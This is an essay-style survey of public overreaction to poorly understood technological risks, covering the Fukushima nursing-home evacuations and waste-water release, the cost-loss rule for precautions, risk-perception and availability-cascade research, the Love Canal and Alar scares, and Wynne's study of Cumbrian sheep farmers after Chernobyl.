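# Public Overreaction to Poorly Understood Technological Risks

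## What counts as an overreaction

An overreaction to a technological risk is a response whose harm and expense far exceeded what the danger warranted, given what people could know when they chose it. After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, nursing homes 20 to 30 km away evacuated all their residents within two weeks, partly out of fear of radiation and partly because supplies were failing. Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation … Higher than the Radiation Risk?* that the hurried evacuation shortened the lives of residents of three homes by a total of about 11,000 days, while radiation would have shortened the lives of residents and staff by a total of 27 days if everyone had stayed another three months.

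Psychologists, economists, sociologists and political scientists disagree about how common overreactions are and whether citizens or officials are more prone to them. The technologies in dispute include the first electric wires, nuclear power, mobile-phone masts and AI data centres.

A response can do great harm and still have been a reasonable choice at the time, so the two figures alone do not show that the nursing homes overreacted. Murakami and colleagues decline to say that the homes chose badly. In March 2011, nobody knew whether the reactors would get worse, medicines were short, and there was no plan for such an evacuation.

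### Hazard, risk and alarm

A hazard is something that can do harm. The risk is how likely the harm is, combined with how bad it would be. HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, uses this distinction in its basic advice to employers, which is to first find what could cause injury or illness, then work out how likely and how serious the harm would be.

The radioactive material that drifted over Minamisoma, where the nursing homes stood, was a hazard, but the risk was small because the doses were small. Murakami and colleagues estimated that staying another 90 days would have exposed residents to an extra 0.40 millisieverts and staff to an extra 0.58. The Japanese government's threshold for ordering an evacuation was 20 millisieverts a year. A decade later, the UN's radiation committee knew of no harm to the health of Fukushima residents that it could attribute directly to radiation (UN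 Information Service, 2021).

A false alarm is a warning about a harm that does not happen. A missed warning is the opposite failure, in which nobody acts on an early warning about a real danger.

### Private behaviour, policy and attacks

People respond to a frightening technology by changing their own behaviour, through government policy, or, in a few cases, by attacking people and property. All three happened in China around 24 August 2023, when Japan began to release treated waste water from the Fukushima plant into the Pacific. According to the BBC's *Fukushima* report of 2023, shoppers bought giant sacks of salt, some because they expected the sea to contaminate later supplies and others because they wrongly believed that salt protects against radiation. The Chinese government banned all seafood from Japan, whose biggest customer was China. Someone threw a rock at a Japanese children's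 school in Qingdao, and a brick hit the Japanese embassy in Beijing. *Japan calls on China to ask citizens to stop harassment* (Yamaguchi, 2023) also reports thousands of crank calls to Fukushima government offices and the plant's operator.

The measurements gave little reason for any of this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had judged in advance that the effect on people and the environment would be negligible, though the BBC also found scientists who wanted more studies. The agency takes its own samples of the diluted water, and its *Tritium Level Far Below Japan's Operational Limit in 14th Batch* reports that the water held far less tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, than the permitted 1,500 becquerels per litre. NEI Magazine reported the same finding for the 23rd release, in September 2026.

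The three responses harm different people. A shopper who hoards salt mostly spends her own money and can stop whenever she likes. An import ban applies to a whole country and takes income from fishing crews abroad who had no say in it. Throwing a rock at a school endangers children who had nothing to do with the water.

Most of the scholarly argument concerns policy. The political scientist Moshe Maor proposed a definition of policy overreaction in 2012, and *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* repeats it: a policy overreaction "imposes objective and/or perceived social costs" without enough benefits, real or perceived, to make up for them. Including perceived costs and benefits makes overreaction a matter of interpretation as well as fact, because people dispute what the costs and benefits are. If only measured contamination counts, the seafood ban spared Chinese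 diners a negligible dose at a high cost to Japan. If the diners' relief from fear counts too, the ban had a benefit, and someone must decide how much it was worth. According to Logically, a data firm cited by the BBC, the Chinese government and state media had been feeding that fear since January. Maor also argues that leaders may overreact on purpose, to please public opinion or to look well informed.

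Maor's definition does not mention what the decision-maker could know. Almost any costly precaution against a danger that never appeared would therefore count as an overreaction, because it turned out to prevent nothing. Separating reasonable precautions from overreactions requires a rule that can be applied before the outcome is known.

### When a precaution pays

Weather forecasting has such a rule, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to work published in 1922. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the loss if it occurs and nobody has prepared, and *C* the cost of the precaution. Doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average. If the precaution gives complete protection, acting costs *C* whether or not the harm occurs. So acting costs less on average whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently, whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

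Suppose a precaution costs 1 billion and the catastrophe would cost 100 billion. The threshold is then 1/100, or 1 per cent. The table shows the average outcome over 100 separate decisions of this kind, at three probabilities of catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe each time | Cost of always acting | Average loss from never acting | Precautions that look needless afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 billion | 10 billion | 99.9 in 100 |
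| 1% | 100 billion | 100 billion | 99 in 100 |
| 5% | 100 billion | 500 billion | 95 in 100 |

When the chance of harm is 1 per cent, acting and not acting cost the same on average. A government that acts just above that level decides correctly every time, but about 99 of its 100 precautions will look wasteful afterwards. At 5 per cent, the precaution saves five times its price on average and still looks needless 95 times out of 100. At 0.1 per cent, acting is clearly an overreaction, but the record would look almost identical to an observer who saw only a handful of cases.

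Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies the same arithmetic to the body's defences. If running from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion's attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal does best to run whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1 per cent. Up to 99 per cent of its flights will then be false alarms, which Nesse considers normal for a good system. People similarly accept that a smoke detector will go off when they burn toast, because it will also warn them of a real fire.

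An alarm is false if the danger turns out not to be real, but whether a decision was bad depends on the odds and costs when it was made. Someone who refuses to spend 1 billion to avert a 5 per cent chance of losing 100 billion will escape the loss 19 times in 20, but the decision is bad every time. A single outcome therefore proves very little about a decision, though a long run of outcomes can prove more. If 1,000 such precautions had met only two real dangers, where the 1 per cent threshold implies at least ten, the people ordering them were probably acting on chances too small to justify the expense.

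The simple rule ignores the fact that false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The boy who cried wolf*, assign dollar values to the fable. Answering a shout costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 an hour, or $60, and losing three sheep at $200 each costs $600. Under the rule, the boy should shout when the chance of a wolf reaches 10 per cent, so as many as nine in ten of his shouts may be false. But after enough false alarms, the villagers stop coming. Roulston and Smith find that when listeners tolerate false alarms poorly, a forecaster does better to warn only at some probability higher than *C*/*L*.

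### What the rule leaves out

The *C* in the formula can include deaths as well as money. At Minamisoma, the evacuation itself killed people. In *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues (2013) traced the 328 people who were living in five of the city's nursing homes on the day of the earthquake. By the end of the study 75 had died, a death rate 2.7 times that of the preceding years. The first move had about twice the mortality of later moves, and the distance travelled made no measurable difference.

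The toll also varied widely from home to home. Three homes left without government help for places that were not ready for them, where residents slept on floor mattresses and medical supplies stopped for three days. One home, a rehabilitation centre with its own medical service, left with suitable vehicles and official support and had no rise in deaths. But another home with good support lost 25 of its 69 residents; its manager thought they had been frailer to begin with.

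This variation affects the figure of 11,000 days. Murakami and colleagues calculated it from the three homes where deaths had risen most steeply, excluding the other two because of their location or type. They also had no estimate of how many residents would have died in a later, better prepared move, so the 27 days they used for comparison leave out those deaths. Their control group was in Soma, a nearby city whose homes were not evacuated. The daily death rate there rose about two and a half times after the disaster, compared with eight times in the evacuated homes, and the shock of the disaster alone would account for only about 880 of the 11,000 days. The evacuation did cause great harm, and much of it probably came from the haste.

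The rule also adds up costs and losses without regard to who bears them. Staff stood to lose 26 of the 27 days that radiation would have taken, because they were younger and a cancer takes decades to develop. Waiting would have spared the residents but shifted harm to the people who looked after them. That exchange looks easy to accept here, because each member of staff would have lost about three and a half hours of life to save each resident some 58 days. But under the rule, a far harsher exchange would be just as acceptable if the total loss were lower, whether or not the people who carry the risk agreed to it.

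The probability *p* is also hard to estimate for a new technology, which has nothing like the long records that forecasters have for frost and storms. In the worked example, an adviser who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5 per cent and one who puts it at 2 per cent will give opposite advice, though neither has made an error in logic. This problem was more acute at Fukushima. The figure of 27 days is based on the radiation that came, whereas the managers who ordered the buses had to consider what might come if the reactors failed further. Murakami and colleagues partly address this by calculating the effect of 100 millisieverts in the first year, the top of the international reference range for emergencies. The loss from radiation would then have been 5,800 days, still only about half the loss from the hurried move. The evacuation therefore did more harm than radiation would have done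 anywhere in the range for which planners prepare, but nobody could say on 22 March 2011 how likely something worse was.

Averages are a poor guide to irreversible losses. *Predictability and economic value* lists two assumptions behind the rule: that the user can express every consequence as a number, and that the user cares only about average expense over the long term. A highways department deciding each winter night whether to treat the roads for ice comes close to meeting both, since money saved in February can offset a bad night in January. A country that might permanently lose a city or a river can't offset that loss later. It has reason to act at a lower probability than *C*/*L*, though the formula doesn't show how much lower. Irreversibility can also be a reason against a precaution. A government can quickly lift an import ban, but it can't undo deaths caused by an evacuation.

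Illegal attacks need a different test. The rule compares costs for someone who has the authority to impose them, such as a government or a person spending her own money. A man who throws a rock at a school has no such authority over the children inside, and the act would be wrong even if it did no damage and the fear behind it were well founded. It also would not reduce the radioactivity in the sea. Many legal systems do excuse a person who damages property to prevent a greater and immediate harm, but the defence is narrow and generally fails where lawful means were available. Evidence about risk can show that an attack was futile or that the attacker was mistaken, and it may affect the sentence, but an attack is not permissible just because its benefits would exceed its costs. An attack also does not show that the wider public has overreacted, since a few people threw stones in 2023 and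 many more only stopped buying Japanese cosmetics.

### Four views

There are four competing views of public fear in cases like these. The first is that people fear more than the harm justifies and drive governments into bad policy. Availability cascades, in which each repetition of a belief makes it seem more plausible and harder to question, add to this fear. The second is that the public sees things that experts' figures leave out, such as who bears a risk and whether they consented to it. Some students of disasters hold a third view, that crowds rarely panic and the damaging fear is among officials, which they call elite panic. A fourth group compares false alarms with missed warnings and concludes that societies more often react too little and too late. These groups disagree about whether expected deaths and money are the right measure of a risk, whether citizens or the authorities overreact,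 and whether needless precautions or missed warnings have done more harm.

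## The view that public fear outruns the harm and drives bad policy

In the 1990s four American scholars argued that the public's intense fear of many small hazards led the government to spend fortunes on them and neglect larger ones. They were the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the economist Timur Kuran, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and Stephen Breyer, a judge who later joined the US Supreme Court. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) wrote that Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning up abandoned waste dumps by 1994. By contrast, they wrote, governments had until recently spent very little to prevent some 400,000 American deaths a year from tobacco and 300,000 from poor diet and lack of exercise.

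### Dread and unfamiliarity

The case starts with how individuals judge a risk. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, handguns, pesticides and nuclear power. The members judged how risky and how beneficial each one was, and how much safer it would have to become before they found it acceptable. They also rated each hazard on nine scales:

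- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether it kills at once or after a delay
- how well the people exposed to it understand it
- how well scientists understand it
- how far a person can control it
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people have learned to live with it or dread it
- how likely an accident or illness is to be fatal

Many of these scales overlap; hazards that people consider new, for instance, also tend to seem poorly understood to them. The researchers averaged the ratings into a grid of 30 hazards by nine scales and used factor analysis to look for a few underlying patterns. The method measures how closely each pair of scales correlates across the hazards. It then finds the weighted sum of the nine ratings that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between hazards, and a second weighted sum that accounts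 for as much as possible of what is left. Each hazard then has two scores instead of nine and can be plotted as a point on a map.

Two factors described most of the pattern. Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk* presents a later version, with more hazards and scales, in which the factors got their current names. Dread combines the ratings for uncontrollable, involuntary, catastrophic and fatal. Unfamiliarity combines the ratings for new, hard to observe, delayed and unknown to science. Nuclear power scores high on both factors, and bicycles score low.

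Dread is the better predictor of people's attitudes. The higher a hazard scores on dread, the riskier people judge it to be and the more strictly they want the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements follow annual deaths much more closely. In a study by Slovic's group, League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 items, while experts ranked it twentieth.

The lay groups thought nuclear power killed very few people in an ordinary year, but they feared a disaster, and that fear explained most of the gap between their death estimates and their risk ratings. The possibility of disaster explained little for most of the other 29 items. So the ratings show what people respond to, but not whether they are mistaken to do so. Kuran and Sunstein accept that a democracy may spend more to prevent an involuntary death than a voluntary one, provided citizens have the facts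 roughly right and have thought about it, but they argue that citizens often don't meet these conditions.

Researchers have since used similar ratings to study attitudes to AI. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate 71 statements about what AI might do in the future. Respondents considered many of the scenarios likely, risky and of little benefit. How much they valued a scenario depended almost entirely on the risks and benefits they saw in it, and its perceived likelihood made no significant difference. The survey did not use the nine scales from 1978, so its results can't be used to place AI on the map of dread and unfamiliarity.

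### Probability neglect

Dread would matter less if people still took account of the odds. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) tested this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. Some participants imagined an experiment that might give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others imagined one that might cost them $20. The researchers told different groups that the chance was 1 per cent or 99 per cent, then asked how much they would pay to avoid the shock or the loss. The table shows the median answers.

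| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

As the chance rose from 1 to 99 per cent, the amount participants would pay to avoid the loss rose 18-fold, while the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half. If a risk is valued at its probability times the harm, someone who would pay $10 to avoid a nearly certain shock should pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1 per cent chance of one, but the participants offered 70 times that amount.

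Psychologists already knew that people give small probabilities too much weight and respond too little to changes in intermediate probabilities. Rottenstreich and Hsee propose that both distortions grow when the outcome arouses strong feeling. A person who pictures an electric shock feels most of the fear as soon as the shock becomes possible, and a higher probability adds little because the picture stays the same.

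In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that the same thing happens with real hazards, including waste dumps and the anthrax letters of 2001. In his experiment on arsenic in drinking water, a vivid description of the cancer made people willing to pay about as much to remove a risk as to remove one ten times larger.

The electric-shock result came from imagined shocks, and an experiment with real ones found something different. *A shocking experiment* had volunteers choose between lotteries that carried different probabilities of an electric shock. They distorted the probabilities about as much as people in earlier studies had when the stake was money. If that is right, people overpay to avoid small chances of any kind of loss, and fear plays no special part. The difference matters for policy because people in the imagined-shock study overpaid much less to avoid losing money than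 to avoid a shock. They would pay $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance of losing $20, so they should have paid about 18 cents to avoid a 1 per cent chance. They offered $1, which is between five and six times as much.

People in both experiments were also told the odds. Someone who lives beside a leaking dump hasn't been given the odds, so they can't be neglecting them.

### How a fear spreads

Kuran and Sunstein argue that an availability cascade, rather than individual bias alone, explains why millions of people focus on the same hazard in the same year. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, a mental shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. These examples come mostly from other people and the news. In 1996, collisions with deer killed 100 people in the United States, but deer rarely made the news, and Americans worried far more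 about chemical waste.

A cascade usually begins with a striking event. Suppose Ames says that a dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but knows little about chemistry, so he takes Ames's word for it. Cotton would have dismissed Ames alone, but she takes two worried neighbours seriously. By the time Entin hears about the dump, all his friends believe it is dangerous, and he assumes that they can't all be wrong. Each has behaved sensibly, since a poorly informed person often does well to learn from others. But Entin has treated his friends' opinions as independent evidence when they all go back to Ames.

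The second force is reputation. Some people doubt the story but repeat it or keep quiet because they fear looking callous or stupid. The next listener hears no dissent and concludes that there is none. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, which Kuran and Sunstein cite, people often agreed with a group's plainly wrong answer about the length of a line. They did so much less when just one other person disagreed with the group.

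The size of a protest can depend on one person, even when the danger stays the same. Suppose ten neighbours live near a dump, and each will speak up once a certain number of others have. The first needs nobody, the second needs one other, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first neighbour speaks, then the second, then the third, until all ten are demanding action. But if the second neighbour is slightly more cautious and waits for two others, officials hear only the first neighbour's complaint. If an organiser then persuades the second neighbour to speak early, the other eight follow.

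Suppose also that only three of the ten privately believe the dump is dangerous. The official still hears ten people say it is, but a secret ballot would show that only three believe it. Kuran and Sunstein therefore want governments to use anonymous surveys. But they cite no such survey from the scares they describe, so they are inferring the private doubts in those cases.

Kuran and Sunstein call the organisers "availability entrepreneurs". These are activists, companies, politicians and others who publicise a danger, or play one down, to start a cascade that suits them. Most of them believe what they say. A cascade can spread a true warning as well as a false one. Kuran and Sunstein credit such campaigns with drawing attention to neglected problems, and note that the same pressures can silence people who warn about a real danger.

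Eleven years earlier, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, asked why events that experts consider minor sometimes have large effects on a whole society. They compare the process to the amplification of a signal. News of an event passes through scientists, reporters, officials, campaign groups and friends, each of whom can make the risk seem larger or smaller. People then act on what they have heard, and their actions do further damage: house prices fall, lawsuits begin, and distrust spreads to other companies in the same industry, as it did after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The framework is good at tracing these harms, but it treats the experts' estimate as the original signal and so assumes that the experts are right.

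Once a fear has produced a policy, the policy can keep the fear going. Maor uses the term "policy bubble" for a policy overreaction that reinforces itself over a long period. Agencies, contractors and politicians come to depend on the programme, and other people take its existence as a sign that the danger is serious. Kuran and Sunstein describe a similar effect, in which people who come to doubt a settled belief gain little by saying so, because one voice is unlikely to change the policy and they may lose friends.

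### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold it to the local school board for $1. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses were then built there. After years of heavy rain, the canal overflowed in 1976, and tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported in 1978 that the levels were not threatening.

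Local newspapers carried stories of burned children and black sludge. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, read them in June 1978 and began knocking on doors. The health department replied with blood-test results but did not explain them, which frightened some residents more. In August the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared an emergency, called the dump a "great and imminent peril" and urged pregnant women and children under two to leave. Gibbs asked what the dump would do to everyone else. The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families.

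Scientists soon began to say the danger was overstated, but new studies reported miscarriages, nervous breakdowns and, in 11 of 36 residents, chromosome damage. The chromosome study leaked before independent scientists had reviewed it, and in May 1980 the *New York Times* put it on the front page. That month residents held two EPA officials hostage. The next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year, when 80 per cent of Americans favoured prompt federal action on dumps, Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean them up.

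Other scientists later discredited the studies of miscarriage and chromosome damage. In 1982 the EPA examined 6,000 samples of soil, air and water and reported no evidence of contamination in the evacuated area. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved Love Canal ever posed a significant risk to anyone. Even so, a 1987 EPA study found that Americans ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, above water pollution and the thinning of the ozone layer.

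The hazard was real, since thousands of tons of toxic waste lay beside a school. The health evidence is also less reassuring than it looked in 1999. State health researchers who followed former residents found no overall excess of cancer, but they reported in 2011 that babies born in the area before the emergency had been premature more often than expected. This is much smaller than the harm in the headlines, and it doesn't prove that chemicals were the cause. Still, it makes the claim of "no significant risk" hard to defend.

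Kuran and Sunstein also judge the relocation largely by evidence that arrived after it. Carter's order cost at least $3 million, or about $4,300 a family, not counting permanent new homes. If avoiding a serious illness was worth $1 million to a family, the move was justified if the chance of such an illness was above about 0.4 per cent. In May 1980, with reports of chromosome damage in the news and the EPA's large survey still two years away, an official could reasonably have thought the chance was that high. So even if the alarm was false, the relocation may not have been an overreaction.

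The case against Superfund is stronger because Congress added $6.9 billion in 1986 and another $5.1 billion in 1990, when the evidence from Love Canal was already available. But the programme covered dumps across the country, and evidence from one site can't establish whether the others were safe.

Government officials also contributed to the fear. Whalen, the state's chief health official, called the site a peril and titled his report *Public Health Time Bomb*, and the Justice Department commissioned the disputed chromosome study. Gibbs drew a natural conclusion from what Whalen had told her.

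### Alar

Alar is a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer and improve their appearance. About 1 per cent of it is UDMH, a carcinogen. In January 1989 its manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a two-year study on rats and mice. Moderate doses of Alar had not increased tumours, but high doses of UDMH had. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated from these results that between 4,700 and 6,200 preschool children would develop cancer, about one in every 4,200 exposed.

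In 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* reported an estimate of the cancer risk from Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones on it. Schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, but Uniroyal, which made Alar, had already withdrawn it from American sale before the end of 1989.

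The environmental group had planned the repetition. It wanted ordinary shoppers to hear the story from many outlets within a short time, and it wanted the story to keep spreading without its help. Wildavsky, whose 1995 book *But Is It True?* examined the evidence behind a series of environmental scares, thought the kindest explanation was that the group had tried to force the government to act.

In 1998, the scientists David Rall and Philip Landrigan still defended the alarm over Alar, writing in the *Washington Post* that it had rested on solid science. A United Nations panel, however, had concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. The growers sued *60 Minutes* for defamation and lost because they could not prove that its statements were false.

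The EPA's lower figure still implies some danger. If 20 to 26 million children were exposed, as the environmental group's numbers imply, a risk of one in 250,000 would mean 80 to 100 cancers. That is a lot to accept for better-looking apples if growers have a safe substitute at a similar price. Kuran and Sunstein allow that the substitutes may have been just as good, though nobody had shown that they were safer.

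Withdrawing the chemical may have been a reasonable precaution, but refusing to eat apples cost growers far more than the risk could justify. It may also have harmed the children it was meant to protect, if parents replaced apples with less healthy food.

### Breyer's remedy

Breyer's 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle* describes a waste site in New Hampshire that came before his court. The companies involved had already cleaned up most of it, and the dispute was over a further $9.3 million to burn the remaining soil. The site was a swamp where no children played, but the burning would raise the number of days a year on which a child could safely eat small amounts of the dirt from 70 to 245.

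In Breyer's account, public alarm pushes Congress into writing rigid laws, and agencies then apply them one hazard at a time. Each agency tries to eliminate the last traces of its own hazard, and nobody asks whether the money would save more lives elsewhere. He proposed a small group of career officials with experience in several agencies and in Congress. The group would have enough prestige and protection from political pressure to rank risks across the whole government and move money from small ones to large ones.

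Kuran and Sunstein cite an estimate that the United States could save another 60,000 lives a year at no extra cost, or spend $31 billion less and save as many as it already did. In the figures they use, safer steering columns and space heaters cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while rules on some carcinogens cost well over $10 million. In 1998, the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argued that the highest such figures depend heavily on discounting, which counts a death from cancer decades from now as a small fraction of a death today. Without discounting, rules against slow-acting chemicals look much less wasteful.

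An overview of risks can also reveal when a precaution creates new dangers. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, killing 230 people, many Americans suspected terrorism, and a new White House commission proposed extensive airport security measures just 45 days into its work. The direct cost to taxpayers was about $400 million a year. Investigators eventually concluded that the cause was a fuel tank explosion. Kuran and Sunstein point out that slower and more expensive flights lead some travellers to drive instead, which is far more dangerous. Officials had earlier dropped a plan to require separate safety seats for small children on aircraft after an analysis showed that it would cause deaths in the same way. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, concludes that nobody can be cautious about everything, because every precaution carries its own risks.

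The advocates differ over how much experts should decide. Kuran and Sunstein support a "Breyer Group" of experts but expect democratic choices to depart from its rankings where citizens have well-thought-out reasons to fear one kind of death more than another. They also propose scientific review of agencies' evidence, a congressional committee to compare risks, and a public website where anyone could look up the odds. In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) gives the public's views less weight, concluding that sensible law will follow statistical evidence rather than the judgement of ordinary people. Dan Kahan, another law professor, replied that Sunstein mistakes disagreements about values for errors of fact.

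Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that scientists can also be overconfident, pursue their own agendas and keep quiet for fear of their colleagues. An insulated agency would also find it easier to ignore the public when the public was right, although Breyer's group would have a duty to look for large risks that nobody was demanding action on. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein treats neglect as a problem as serious as hysteria and suggests that vivid examples can cure it, because people protect themselves better when they remember a disaster. A government that followed this advice would be deliberately using the availability heuristic, and would need to judge correctly which dangers to make vivid.

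## The view that the public sees what experts' figures leave out

Paul Slovic, whose research group ran the surveys of dread, interpreted them more favorably to the public than Sunstein did. He argued that experts rank hazards mostly by how many people each one kills in a year. Lay people also consider whether those at risk agreed to it, whether they share the benefits, whether anyone can control the danger, and whether a single accident could kill thousands. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic accepted that lay people often lack facts, but he thought their idea of risk was richer than the experts' and deserved respect from policy-makers.

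A quarry where one worker dies each year on average has the same expected death toll as a chemical plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 1,000 people in the next town. But the quarry workers earn extra for the danger and can leave, while the townspeople get nothing for the risk they bear, and an explosion would also destroy their town. People can therefore want stricter rules for the plant even when they have calculated the expected deaths correctly.

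A regulator who follows this preference and counts a death in the town as ten times worse than a death in the quarry will spend up to ten times as much to prevent the death in the town. If the budget is fixed, some quarry workers will die who could have been saved with the same money.

Some real rankings fit Slovic's explanation. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* recounts that experts in a 1987 EPA study ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. In polls from about the same time, the public worried most about hazardous waste and ranked indoor air pollution much lower. Radon is a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. No company put it there or profits from it, and householders can test for it and ventilate the basement, whereas the neighbours of a waste dump can do little except move. But many Americans in 1987 may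 not have known that radon causes lung cancer. Both explanations predict the same ranking, so the polls can't show which is right.

Slovic also pointed out that an accident carries information. A train crash may kill many people without changing anyone's opinion of trains, which are familiar. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause far more alarm, because people take it as a sign of worse to come. This can be sound reasoning. Suppose engineers expect one serious accident in every 10,000 years of a plant's operation, and one happens within the first 500. If their estimate was right, the chance of an accident that early was only about 5 per cent. The public then has good reason to suspect that the engineers were too optimistic, even if nobody died.

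### Accidents that nobody planned for

The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to expect such optimism. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways designers did not intend and operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

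His main example was Three Mile Island. A pump that supplied cooling water failed. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance two days earlier. A relief valve then opened to reduce pressure in the reactor and stuck open. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had gone out. The reactor was losing water, but the operators thought it held too much, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Each fault was minor, and nobody had planned for all of them together.

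Engineers usually calculate the chance of an accident by listing the ways a plant can fail, estimating the probability of each and adding them up. A failure that nobody thought of adds nothing to the total, so the estimate tends to be too low. Extra safety devices protect against known failures but also add parts that can interact in new ways. Perrow thought that the technologies people dread most tend to be complex and tightly coupled, and that the public had therefore sensed something the calculations missed. He wanted governments to abandon nuclear power and restrict genetic engineering.

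Perrow's argument implies that accidents will happen eventually, but it doesn't establish how often they will happen or how many people they will kill. An accident every 100 years and one every 100,000 years are both inevitable in his sense. Other researchers studied air traffic control and American aircraft carriers, which also look complex and tightly coupled, and found remarkably few accidents. They credited constant training, spare capacity and a habit of reporting mistakes. Perrow gives good reason to treat experts' estimates as more uncertain, but that uncertainty doesn't support any particular fear about what an accident would do.

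### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Experts can also overlook things that local people know. After the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium on to the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed sheep farmers there and, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), described a series of confident official statements that turned out to be wrong.

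Scientists and political leaders first dismissed the effects of the fallout as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria, and its scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks. When that period ended, the government extended the ban indefinitely. More than 4,000 British farms were then under restriction, and about 150 in Cumbria still were when Wynne wrote. The last of these controls ended in 2012.

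The forecast failed because the scientists' model assumed alkaline clay soil, which binds caesium and keeps it out of plants. On that soil, lambs would have eaten the contamination once and then been rid of it. But the Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile, so plant roots kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it. Nothing in Wynne's interviews suggests that the farmers knew this either. Some ecologists told him that they had known, and that the government had ignored their warnings.

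The farmers did know about sheep. Scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on test plots and fenced sheep in to measure its effect. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition inside a fence and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, then quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but the valleys had so little grass that one farmer said the flocks would turn it to desert in days. Some farmers who followed official advice to wait before selling missed the deadline and lost their right to compensation.

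Neither side was fully right about where the caesium came from. Many farmers privately suspected Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread caesium over much the same hills. Scientists replied that they could tell the sources apart by the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134, which rises with age because caesium-134 decays much faster. The ratio was about two to one in Chernobyl's fresh fallout and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield, and they said the samples clearly pointed to Chernobyl. According to Wynne, they later admitted that only about half the caesium had come from there, and the rest from other sources, including the 1957 fire and weapons tests. An even mixture of the two kinds would have a ratio of nearly four to one, so the method could have revealed more than one source. But farmers who blamed Sellafield for all of the caesium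 were also wrong, since its share must have been less than half.

When Wynne asked farmers why they doubted the scientists' test, many talked about the secrecy that followed the 1957 fire. He came to see this as a real answer. People who cannot repeat a measurement can still ask whether the person reporting it has been right before, admits mistakes, listens to others or has something to hide. These are sensible ways to judge a source, but they can't settle where the caesium came from, because an official who has been wrong or evasive before may be right this time.

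The interviews also revealed hidden beliefs, which Kuran and Sunstein could only infer in their own cases, but here people were hiding fear. Farmers didn't voice their suspicions in media interviews because relatives and neighbours worked at Sellafield. An official who took their silence for confidence in the plant would have been wrong.

*Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of later research, criticises such interviews for mostly finding, unsurprisingly, that people struggle with science and distrust experts. The Cumbrian study found more, because events confirmed what the farmers had said about their sheep.

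### Values or blunders

In 2006 Slovic joined Dan Kahan, the law professor Donald Braman and the communication scholar John Gastil in a long reply to Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*. Kahan had already summarised their objection in a 2005 blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*. He called Sunstein's theory the "irrational weigher" model, in which people try to weigh costs against benefits and do it badly. The four proposed that people instead form beliefs about danger that fit their idea of a good society, a process they call cultural cognition.

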